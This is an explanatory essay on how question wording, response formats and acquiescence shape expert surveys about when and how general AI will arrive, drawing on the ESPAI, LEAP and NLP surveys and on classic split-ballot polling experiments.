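# How question wording shapes expert surveys on the path to general AI

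## What these surveys ask, and how a wording effect is measured

An expert survey on artificial intelligence (AI) collects forecasts and opinions from people who study or build the technology. Their answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in October 2023 when machines will be able to outdo people at all work. The median answer was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. All the respondents had recently published at one of the same six venues, and all of them answered within the same fortnight. The earlier date is still cited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, gave 2047 as the median from the most recent large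 expert survey. Anyone using such a date needs to know how much of it comes from researchers' beliefs about AI and how much from the wording of the question.

### When, and by what path

Most of these surveys ask when general AI will arrive. It is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though organisers define it differently or leave it undefined. Some surveys also ask whether present methods will get there with more computing power and data, or whether the field needs new ideas.

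Experts have been polled about timing since at least 1973, when the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. For their own survey, in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wanted a term not already tied to any camp, and chose "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term but made the definition more demanding, from a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their 2016 survey became the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the series, reuses almost all of the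 2016 questions. Between those two surveys, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers from the same conferences using their own definition, and also re-interviewed 49 of the 2016 respondents. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a newer design, LEAP, which gives the same experts a new set of questions every month.

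Path questions are rarer and less uniform. Müller and Bostrom gave people a list of 17 entries and let them tick as many as they liked. Cognitive science came top with 48%, artificial neural networks came fourth with 40%, and 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. 17% agreed. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) came closest to asking about general AI itself. According to the technology news site TechSpot, 76% of its respondents thought that scaling up was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

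| Organiser | Year | Respondents | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170, from two sets of conference attendees, a Greek AI association and a list of highly cited AI authors | Years for fixed probabilities; tick list for path |
| Grace and colleagues (ESPAI) | 2016 | 352 authors at two machine-learning conferences | Years for fixed probabilities, or probabilities for fixed years |
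| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 authors at the same two conferences, plus 49 from the 2016 survey | As in 2016 |
| AI Impacts (ESPAI) | 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences | As in 2016 |
| Michael and colleagues (NLP Community Metasurvey) | 2022 | 327 published NLP researchers | Four-point agree-disagree scale; guesses about others' answers |
| Grace and colleagues (ESPAI) | 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | As in 2016 |
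| AAAI | 2025 | 475, two-thirds of them academics | Mixed: worded scales, percentages, tick lists |
| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP) | 2025–26 | 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy | Quantiles and probabilities; metaprediction for AGI |

### How respondents answer

ESPAI respondents answer timing questions in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the event will have happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI, the organisers use 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier survey that they have kept so that the results stay comparable.) Both formats give points on the same curve, which shows the respondent's probability that the event will have happened by each date. Someone who sees a 50% chance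 by 20 years from now has also given their probability for 20 years. Grace and colleagues therefore call the formats logically equivalent, but add that their respondents did not treat them that way.

Grace and colleagues calculate a headline date by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average crosses 50%. They publish that year as the median, though it may not match any respondent's answer. The choice of method shifts the date slightly. Averaging the curves gives 2061 for the 2016 answers, while Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of the fitted parameters. Answers of "never" are hard to handle with any such method. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box, which 28 of their respondents ticked for the 90% point, and left those answers out of the averages. The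 2023 ESPAI analysts entered "never" as 100 million years.

LEAP panelists mostly forecast measurable quantities by giving quantiles. Their median 25th-percentile forecast for the share of US working hours that will involve help from generative AI in 2030 was 9%, meaning a three-in-four chance that the true share will be at least 9%. For AGI, the organisers used a metaprediction, a forecast of what other respondents will say rather than of the event itself. In the spring 2026 wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers, panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, supposing that it happened at all. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Since 2050 is the midpoint of a forecast that assumes agreement happens,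 a panelist who gave exactly those two answers sees a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of agreement by then. The median 75% point was 2065, which makes the chance 60% by that year, so the even chance falls between 2050 and 2065.

Path questions mostly use worded scales. An agree-disagree question states a claim and asks how far the respondent agrees with it. Michael and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option because they wanted people to take a side. An item-specific question has answer options that name the quantity itself, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely". For some of these questions, the ESPAI team prints a percentage range beside each label, such as 21–40% for "unlikely".

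### The split-ballot experiment

Comparing two surveys that used different wordings is a poor way to measure the effect of wording. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 for HLMI, while the 2016 ESPAI's forecast was 2061. The 2016 ESPAI used a more demanding definition, which should lead to a later date, but it also surveyed different people, about three years afterwards, and combined their answers differently. The difference in respondents alone could produce a gap of that size. In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

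A split-ballot experiment removes these rival explanations. The researcher divides the sample at random into two halves and shows each half a different version of the question, as described in *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024), a case study from the survey research organisation NORC. Since only chance decides who sees which version, both halves should contain about the same mix of Asian and North American graduates, of optimists and sceptics, and of every other trait, including those nobody recorded. Any difference between the two halves' answers is then the effect of the version plus some random noise, according to EGAP's guide for researchers, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*.

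Pollsters have long used the method on the public. In January 2002 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or on an alternative. The alternative was chosen by 34% when it was worded "foreign policy" and by 52% when it was worded "the war on terrorism", although fighting terrorism abroad is part of foreign policy. In 2019 Pew asked half of a sample about the availability of "jobs" and the other half about "good jobs", and again the two halves answered differently.

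The arithmetic is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who give a certain answer under each version, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers who saw each version. The estimated wording effect is

d = p₁ − p₂

and its standard error, which is roughly how far d tends to stray from the true difference through the luck of the draw, is

SE(d) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

In an invented example, a computer randomly assigns 480 researchers, 240 to each version. One half reads the statement "Scaling up current methods will lead to AGI", and 57% agree. The other half rates how likely it is that scaling up current methods will lead to AGI, and 46% choose an answer on the likely side. So d is 11 points. The two terms under the square root are 0.57 × 0.43 / 240 = 0.00102 and 0.46 × 0.54 / 240 = 0.00104. Their sum is 0.00206, which gives a standard error of 0.045, or 4.5 points. A 95% interval, about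 two standard errors either side, runs from 2 to 20 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but its true size could be trivial or very large. With 120 people per version, the same percentages would have a standard error of 6.4 points, and the interval would include zero. If AAAI had split its 475 respondents in half, each group would have had about 240 people.

The ESPAI data contain a real example, which compares averages instead of shares. In 2022, one random group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will do so. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so its estimate should be lower. Instead it was higher, with a mean of 20.5% from 162 people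 against 15.7% from 149. For averages, each term under the root is the squared standard deviation divided by the number of people, which here gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 4.8-point gap is less than twice that, so AI Impacts was right to say it might be noise. In 2023, the organisers asked both questions again. The gap was smaller, with a mean of 19.4% from 661 people against 16.2% from 1,321, but the standard error had fallen to 1.2 points, which made the gap hard to attribute to chance.

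Some wording changes have no detectable effect. Grace and colleagues described AI safety research to their respondents, with examples, before asking how much priority it deserves. A random part of the sample also saw an example about measuring bias in AI models. The two versions gave practically the same result across 1,329 answers.

Randomisation measures the effect of a whole version, and versions can differ in several ways at once. In 2023, for instance, respondents who got the question about all occupations first had to think about four particular jobs, while those who got the question about all tasks did not. The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 therefore reflects all the differences between the two versions combined.

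### Sampling error, non-response and wording error

The standard error covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which people end up in the sample. It shrinks as the sample grows. If all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey had answered the same question, a share near 50% would have had a standard error of under one percentage point.

Non-response error arises when the people who reply to a survey differ from those who don't, and inviting more people doesn't fix it. In 2023 the ESPAI team tried to contact every author at six venues and wrote to 20,066 addresses, but only 15% of the working addresses produced a reply. Müller and Bostrom's figures show how uneven response rates can shift a result. Attendees of two AGI conferences made up a fifth of the people invited but more than two-fifths of the respondents, because 65% of them replied, compared with 10% of those invited from the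 Greek AI association. The AGI attendees' median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050, and the overall median was 2040.

Organisers can only partly check for this kind of tilt. For the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues looked up 399 researchers who had not replied and found that they differed slightly from respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had somewhat lower citation records and more often worked in universities. The NLP survey reached about 5% of its target group, and 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association. Murphy and colleagues reweighted LEAP's answers to match the people they had set out to reach, and the headline results held. These checks cannot detect an opinion that makes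 people more likely to reply but is unrelated to any recorded trait.

Wording error is the part of an answer that comes from how the organisers phrase the question. More respondents or a perfect response rate would not reduce it. Even if every AI researcher took part, questions about tasks and questions about occupations could still yield different dates. The split ballot measures the effect of wording well because both halves of the sample are recruited in the same way. Any bias from non-response affects both halves, so most of it cancels out when their answers are compared.

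That holds only as long as the halves stay comparable after the random assignment. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later, and the analysts removed those answers. Such answers are impossible because an event that has happened by one date has also happened by every later date. A few people had apparently divided 100% among the three dates of the fixed-years format, as if the dates were rival options, a mistake that can't occur when respondents fill in years. If one format loses more confused respondents than the other, the two groups left for analysis are no longer quite alike.

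A split ballot also doesn't show which version is more accurate, since d measures only how far apart they are, and both may be inaccurate. When the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats gave different dates in 2016, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which was more accurate, and averaged the two.

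## Three views of what a wording effect shows

When a split ballot finds a gap between two versions of a question about AGI, and the gap is too large for chance, there are three views of what it shows. On the construction view, respondents had no settled forecast and built one from whatever the question brought to mind. On the underlying-belief view, they had a forecast, but the wording distorted it. On the different-events view, they gave sound answers to two different questions.

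How people should use the surveys depends on which view is right. On the construction view, there is little reason to quote a median year. On the underlying-belief view, the year is doubtful, but changes in it from one survey to the next are informative. On the different-events view, people can quote both 2047 and 2116 if they give the definition used for each. Most people who have argued about AI surveys hold some mixture of the three.

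### How people answer a question

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a question into four parts, which Effortmark's *Book review* lists as comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. A researcher asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing first has to settle what "every task" covers, and whether it includes plumbing. Then she recalls what seems relevant, perhaps a surprising new model or a project of her own that stalled. She combines these into a rough sense of how far off HLMI is, filling in what she doesn't know. Finally she turns that sense into a year, quite possibly a round one.

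Wording can affect any of these steps. Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" may change what she thinks the question is about. Listing particular jobs before the question may change what she recalls. In principle, asking for a probability instead of a year changes only the last step.

In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) later wrote that this account neglects people's motives and the social side of a survey, and recommended two supplements. One is satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough to move on. The other treats the survey as a conversation, in which respondents work out what the person asking must have in mind. Both seem relevant to ESPAI, which in 2023 paid researchers $50 for about 15 minutes.

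### The construction view

The fullest theory behind this view is in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, by the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992). It tries to explain why people's answers to opinion polls change over time and with things that should not matter, such as the order of questions. When Americans answered the same policy question twice, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be able to work in Russia.

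Zaller and Feldman call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration". Their theory has three axioms. The first is that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. The second is that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are on their mind at that moment. The third is that chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but those a person has thought about recently are more likely to.

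To test this, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study that interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked them to say what came to mind about each question. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. Among respondents who had to stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some sign of conflict. But conflict within one interview barely predicted who would change their answer in the next. People mostly seem not to notice that they have reasons on both sides, and the teacher was presumably sincere both times.

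Zaller and Feldman therefore reject Philip Converse's older, harsher theory that many respondents have no opinion and choose almost at random. They argue that respondents have real reasons for their answers but no finished opinion until someone asks for one. Zaller is blunter in his book of the same year. According to adambrown.info's notes on it, *Zaller*, most of what pollsters measure "does not exist except in the presence of a pollster".

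In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander applies the same idea to AI researchers. He starts from the first ESPAI, where the wording about tasks and the wording about occupations gave dates more than 70 years apart. He compares this with a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". He doubts that the terms confused anyone. He thinks people with firm convictions would have given the same answer either way, while those without them "generated an opinion on the fly". Many ESPAI respondents build vision software or robot arms, and may never have thought about human-level AI in the terms the survey used.

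He also guesses at where the numbers come from. According to Platt's Law, a half-joke named after Charles Platt, forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Thirty years sounds far off but not hopeless, and it probably falls after the forecaster's career ends. If people choose a number of years because of how it sounds, they will choose the same number whatever year it is.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) made a more cautious argument about LEAP in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard objected to a question with three scenarios for 2030 because even the slowest looked like AGI or nearly so. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that a large framing effect would either appear in the panel's other answers too or make them inconsistent with the answers to the scenario question.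 Bouchard responded that relying on this check is like running a drug trial without a control group, since measuring how much the wording influenced people requires a second version of the question.

I think Tereick's check can catch a distortion peculiar to one question, since that would leave a mismatch, but not a distortion that all the questions share. Bouchard is right that one version is not enough, but that shows only that the size of the wording effect is unknown, not that the panelists lack beliefs.

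A theory of voters may not apply to experts. Zaller and Feldman allow that some people, such as political activists, have consistent views that no new consideration will upset, and AI researchers may be more like activists than ordinary voters. The 2023 ESPAI asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest. That question was about impacts, not dates, but the result suggests that few respondents arrived with a worked-out forecast. Zaller later changed his position a little. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, he wrote that the sampling model "remains sound" but that his 1992 book underrated opinions that political elites cannot easily shape.

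### The underlying-belief view

In survey research, this view goes back to Christopher Achen, who argued in 1975 that people have stable attitudes and that vague questions blur them. Zaller and Feldman complain that the blur is often half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody has said what it consists of. Still, people who run surveys mostly assume something like what Achen did, and they have some good arguments.

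Katja Grace, who has led every ESPAI, answered its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She grants that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across framings, and that they differ so widely from one another that most must be well off. But she points out that neither problem shows whether the group's combined forecast is any good. To deal with the inconsistency, she puts several framings to random groups and keeps nearly all the questions identical from survey to survey, so that she can report changes over time. The team also tests questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which should catch misreadings before the survey goes out.

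Her best example is the risk of extinction. In 2023, four differently worded questions about outcomes of that kind had medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. One asked only about the next 100 years, and another only about loss of control. Anyone who gives 5% to a narrower risk must give at least 5% to the broader one, so the claim that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk holds up across the wordings. I don't think medians ranging from 5% to 10% are a precise measurement, but the claim doesn't require one.

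Grace also responds to critics who suspect that a different prompt could bring these estimates down to almost nothing. She argues that if people really believed the near-zero figure, their answers should move towards it as they think more about the subject and come across other rare dangers. In the survey, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had thought less.

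Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, defended the panel on similar grounds in the comments under Bouchard's post. Murphy wrote that framing is "always at play everywhere" and that researchers should try to limit its influence. One imperfect question matters less among many, Murphy argued, and a noisy measurement can still contain signal. Murphy added that LEAP includes its own framing tests.

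Survey researchers have held the middle position for decades. Howard Schuman, in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* (2012), rejects both "survey fundamentalism", which takes the published numbers literally, and "survey cynicism", which holds that clever wording can produce any result. The more technical version is the form-resistant correlation hypothesis. Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, define it as the claim that relationships between answers, and between answers and other traits, stay the same however the questions are asked. They wrote the paper because studies of what parents value in children seemed to contradict the hypothesis, since ratings and rankings gave different patterns.

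For AI surveys, the hypothesis would mean that differences between groups persist when the wording changes. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If those answers reflect an underlying belief, the same respondents should also give earlier dates than others for the automation of all occupations, even though everyone gives later dates for that question.

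### The different-events view

Some gaps between answers to different versions of a question are plainly not errors. In Pew's experiment with "jobs" and "good jobs", a respondent could truthfully say that jobs were plentiful and good ones scarce. Grace and colleagues say the gap between answers about tasks and occupations would seem to be a framing effect "insofar as" both questions refer to the same event, and then list reasons to doubt that they do. Murphy also thinks people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations.

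Grace had used this kind of explanation in 2017. When the first ESPAI asked about HLMI in the format that earlier surveys had used, the median date was 2057, compared with 2035 to 2050 in those surveys. This surprised her, given how much progress machine learning had made in between, but she wrote in AI Impacts' *Some survey results* that the new definition made it less surprising. The team had adopted that definition partly because it feared that earlier respondents had taken HLMI to mean something fairly modest.

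People can also interpret the same text as describing different events. Bouchard thought LEAP's slow scenario was close to AGI, while Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. Because of such differences, two people who agree about the next five years could give different answers, and two who disagree could give the same answer.

The different-events view can't explain some wording effects. ESPAI's two response formats ask about exactly the same event, so a difference between their answers must have another cause. The view also can't explain, from the events as written, why ESPAI's narrower extinction question, about loss of control, had the higher average, because a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Someone could defend the view by supposing that people read "future AI advances" more narrowly than it is written,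 but that starts to look like a wording shift.

### The model

A simple equation separates the three views:

A = B(E) + W + ε

A is a respondent's answer, here a number of years from now. E is the event as the respondent understands it, which may not be the event the organisers meant, and B(E) is when the respondent believes it will happen. W is the shift in the answer that the wording causes without changing E. ε is noise, which varies from person to person and day to day and averages out to zero.

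With enough people in a split ballot the noise cancels, and the expected gap between the versions is

d = [B(E₁) − B(E₂)] + [W₁ − W₂]

where B and W now stand for averages over the respondents. A 69-year gap could be 69 + 0, 0 + 69 or 40 + 29, and d comes out the same each time. On the different-events view the first bracket is large. On the underlying-belief view B is stable and the second bracket is large, with plenty of noise around individual answers.

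The construction view fits less neatly, since it denies that there is a fixed B for the wording to act on. Zaller and Feldman's axioms suggest what to put in its place. Suppose that k considerations come to mind, each of which would suggest some date if it were the only one, and that these dates average m years from now. The question supplies one more, which suggests c years. The answer is the average of all of them, (km + c)/(k + 1), and subtracting m gives the shift:

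W = (c − m)/(k + 1)

Suppose a researcher's own considerations average 30 years, and the question makes her think of a job that machines might not do for 90 years. If only one consideration of her own comes to mind, W is 30 and she answers 60 years. With five, W is 10 and she answers 40. With eleven, she answers 35. These numbers are invented, but averaging means that the more someone has already thought about the subject, the less the question affects the answer.

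So the construction view and the underlying-belief view differ partly in degree. A person with a large stock of considerations has something very like a belief, and its value is m. The views still differ on W, which should shrink with more thought on the construction view but need not on the underlying-belief view.

### What each view predicts

| | Construction | Underlying belief | Different events |
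|---|---|---|---|
| Greater expertise | Gap shrinks if people have thought about this particular question | Gap shrinks with practice at giving forecasts; knowing AI helps less | Gap stays or grows, because experts see the difference |
| Sharper definitions | Gap changes little, or moves with the examples in the definition | Less scatter, but shifts from the response format remain | Gap closes once both versions define the same event |
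| Same wording, years later | The distance stays the same, so the date slides | The date holds until evidence moves it, and all wordings move the same way | Each version can follow its own path |
| Comparison with events | Forecasts match what sounded plausible, and get the order of milestones wrong | Each wording errs in a consistent direction, with the order about right | Each forecast is about right for its own event |

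On the construction view, AI researchers should be protected from wording effects only if they have already thought about the question, such as when AI will replace surgeons, and publishing at an AI conference doesn't show that they have. Zaller and Feldman report that politically aware people give steadier answers over time, but they also cite work showing that question effects occur among all types of respondents, including sophisticated ones. Their prediction that making people stop and think before answering would make their answers more stable a month later failed. The comparison was flawed because only one version offered a "no interest" option, which left different kinds of people in the two groups. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a survey can produce considered opinions by telling people to reflect. Tourangeau and colleagues, whose work Zaller and Feldman also describe,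 found that earlier questions shifted the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered important, by 19 percentage points on average, and had no effect on the rest. So it would help to know which AI researchers feel torn about timelines, as well as which ones are experts.

A sharper definition is most useful on the different-events view, because it acts directly on E. If both versions carry the same full definition, the first bracket should be close to zero and any remaining gap is wording shift. But definitions usually come with examples, and examples are considerations. A definition that mentions surgeons may settle what the event is while making it seem further away.

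Repeating a question to the same people does not by itself distinguish Zaller and Feldman's theory from Achen's, because both imply that a person's answers will vary around a stable centre. Their predictions differ when time passes without relevant news. Someone who believes general AI will arrive in 2040 should answer 24 years in 2016 and 18 years in 2022. Someone who picks a number of years that sounds right will answer 24 both times, which moves the date to 2046. In practice there is always news, and a burst of AI progress should bring dates forward under either theory. But if the news only made AI more vivid, the dates should drift back as it fades from memory.

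The defence of trends also depends on how the wording shifts answers. Suppose the average belief about HLMI moves from 30 years away to 20. A wording that always adds 15 years will show a move from 45 to 35, which is the right size. A wording that doubles every distance will show a move from 60 to 40, which is in the right direction but twice the true change. If the wording effect W changes between surveys because the same words bring different things to mind, even the direction may be wrong.

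The hardest test of a forecast is comparison with events. Grace and colleagues accept that if seemingly unimportant changes in framing produce large changes in the answers, even the averages are probably not an accurate guide. If two versions of a question name the same event and their forecasts are d years apart, at least one forecast must be wrong by d/2 years or more, whenever the event occurs. For 2047 and 2116, that is more than 34 years. If the events differ, this bound doesn't apply and both dates could be right, but no one will know for decades. The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry, and AI has already reached many of them.

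## Do agree-or-disagree questions inflate agreement?

Much of the evidence about how researchers see the path to AGI comes from agree-disagree questions. In Michael and colleagues' 2022 survey of NLP researchers, 57% agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI. Some may have agreed partly because the survey presented the claim and invited agreement. Experiments on the general public show this effect, which can exceed 20 points among people with little schooling. Among people as educated as AI researchers, it is probably about ten points at most, and some wordings push answers towards disagreement instead.

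### Why people agree too readily

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) count more than a hundred studies that found it in some respondents, and they offer several explanations. Some people are agreeable by temperament and dislike friction. Some take the statement as a hint of what the researcher believes and defer to the researcher as better informed. Others are satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. People tend to look for reasons a claim is true before reasons it is false, so those who stop early usually agree.

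A professor answering a survey written by colleagues has little reason to defer to them. Satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough, is a more plausible cause of inflated agreement. An NLP researcher who read the statement about progress towards AGI in 2022 could easily have thought of GPT-3, a language model that had impressed the field two years earlier, and ticked "agree" before considering what GPT-3 couldn't do.

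The agree-or-disagree format also adds a step. Saris and colleagues point out that a statement such as "I am usually happy" is about frequency. The respondent has to recognize this, decide how often she is happy, and then translate that frequency into a degree of agreement. Asking her how often she is happy would remove the translation. People also translate differently. Some use "strongly agree" to mean that they are happy nearly all the time, and others use it to mean that they are very sure they are usually happy.

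### What people mean by "disagree"

Saris and colleagues use the statement "I am generally a happy person" to show that people can disagree with the same statement for very different reasons. A person may disagree because she is unhappy or because she rarely feels much either way. She may also be happy 55% of the time and think that too little for "generally", or be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. The survey organisers will count all of these people as less happy than those who agreed, which is wrong in the last case.

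The degree word causes the trouble because it marks one point on a scale, leaving people on both sides of that point to disagree. "Significant" does the same in the AGI statement. Researchers who think language models are a small step towards AGI should disagree, and so should those who think the models lead nowhere. Those who think the models have already covered most of the distance will probably agree, but may find the statement understated.

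The NLP survey gives direct evidence that an extreme statement can lower agreement. One of its statements was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Some respondents wrote in to say that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with a milder one. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously worried. Any tendency to say yes did not make up for the extreme wording.

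### Turning the statement round

Reversing a statement gives a simple test for acquiescence. Suppose that a share c of people agree with anything, and that a share t of everyone else believes the claim. The shares that agree with the original statement, A, and with its reverse, R, are then

A = c + (1 − c)t

R = c + (1 − c)(1 − t)

If a share c of respondents agree with any statement, and everyone else agrees with either a claim or its opposite but not both, then A + R = 1 + c, where A is the share who agree with the claim and R is the share who agree with its opposite. In an invented survey that shows the claim to half the respondents and its opposite to the other half, 57% of the first group might agree and 51% of the second. The sum would be 108%, so 8% of people would be agreeing with anything, and the share of the rest who believed the claim would be (0.57 − 0.08)/0.92, or 53%.

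In 1941 Donald Rugg reported a famous experiment in which half of an American sample was asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. According to Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. At most 25% can have said yes to allowing them, so the two yes answers add up to at most 79%. Acquiescence alone would have pushed the sum above 100%, so a stronger effect was working in the opposite direction.

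Frankovic, who directed surveys for CBS News, suggests that "forbid" is a harsh word and that "allow" may sound like approval, so people without firm opinions say no to both. A Dutch study, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry*, concludes that the gap arises because people asked about forbidding and people asked about allowing hold similar attitudes but turn them into a yes or a no differently.

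Rugg's result has held up well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Investigating variation in replicability*, and Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that the result turned up in 36 replications in ten countries and seven languages. It doesn't appear on every topic. In a 1989 American survey that Frankovic mentions, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it.

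Silber and colleagues also tested a different wording effect and found that it depended on who was asked. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said they would allow someone to make a speech against religion, and 71.7% said they would allow someone "the freedom" to make one. When Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries, the extra words raised support in the United States and four other countries, but not in the remaining six. They think the word "freedom" raises support only where people value freedom highly. If so, experiments on the public can show what kinds of wording effect to look for among AI researchers, but they are a weak guide to how large those effects will be.

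*Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger reversal experiment, run before the 2014 local elections in Utrecht. The researchers randomly varied the wording of 16 of the 30 statements on a website that matches voters with parties. For example, some users read that the city should allow the most polluting cars into the centre, while others read that it should ban them. Other changes added a "not" to a statement. More than 31,000 people answered on a five-point scale from "completely agree" to "completely disagree".

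The effects were tiny on average. Holleman and colleagues scored all answers so that a higher number meant a more favourable view of the thing in question, and found a mean of 3.03 for positive wordings and 3.08 for those with words like "ban". Adding "not" moved the mean from 2.98 to 3.00. Both shifts go against acquiescence, because people were slightly more reluctant to agree with a negative statement than to disagree with a positive one. But the effect varied widely between questions with words like "ban". The estimates for the middle 80% ran from −0.59 to +0.69 of a scale point, so an organiser can't use the small average to predict the effect on a particular question.

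### A statement against a choice

Another way to test for inflated agreement, besides reversing the claim, is to change the question's format. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked half of its sample whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half had to choose whether men are better suited, women are better suited, or both are equally suited. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported the result in their 1981 book on question wording, and Schuman and Scott repeated the test with 1982 data in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988).

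In 1974, 47.0% agreed with the statement, but only 33.1% picked the same view from the list. With about 700 people in each half, the standard error of the 13.9-point gap is 2.6 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In 1982 the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%, a gap of 13.3 points.

Some of this gap is probably acquiescence. But the version with choices also offered "equally suited" as an answer, while people who saw only the statement had to think of that alternative themselves. On the construction view of survey answers, being shown that alternative could produce a difference even if nobody had any urge to agree.

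Education made a difference:

| Years of schooling | 1974: agreed with statement | 1974: chose the same view | 1982: agreed with statement | 1982: chose the same view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | 56.6% | 33.3% | 54.5% | 32.7% |
| 12 | 44.5% | 37.5% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 13 or more | 38.7% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 19.9% |

Among people who left school early, the gap between question formats was 23 points in 1974 and 22 in 1982. Among people with some education beyond high school, it was 11 points in 1974 and 4 in 1982, and the 4-point gap is within sampling error. Schuman and Scott found that the effect of format differed significantly by education in 1982. The 1974 result was borderline, and later telephone surveys gave even weaker evidence of a difference.

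### Does expertise protect people?

AI researchers are better educated than almost anyone in those samples, and they know more about AI than the public knows about politics. Holleman and colleagues combined education and interest in politics into a five-step measure of political sophistication. For statements with words like "ban", the standardised wording effect fell from 0.39 in the least sophisticated group to 0.06 in the most sophisticated. Education and interest in politics showed similar patterns when tested separately, but only the result for education was significant.

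That is encouraging for expert surveys, but the wider record is mixed. Holleman and colleagues review earlier studies in which people with strong attitudes resisted the forbid-allow effect, others in which attitude strength made no difference, and a couple in which people with more intense opinions showed larger effects. One reason may be that interest and knowledge are different. A researcher can care a great deal about AGI without having worked out how much closer the latest models have brought the field to it.

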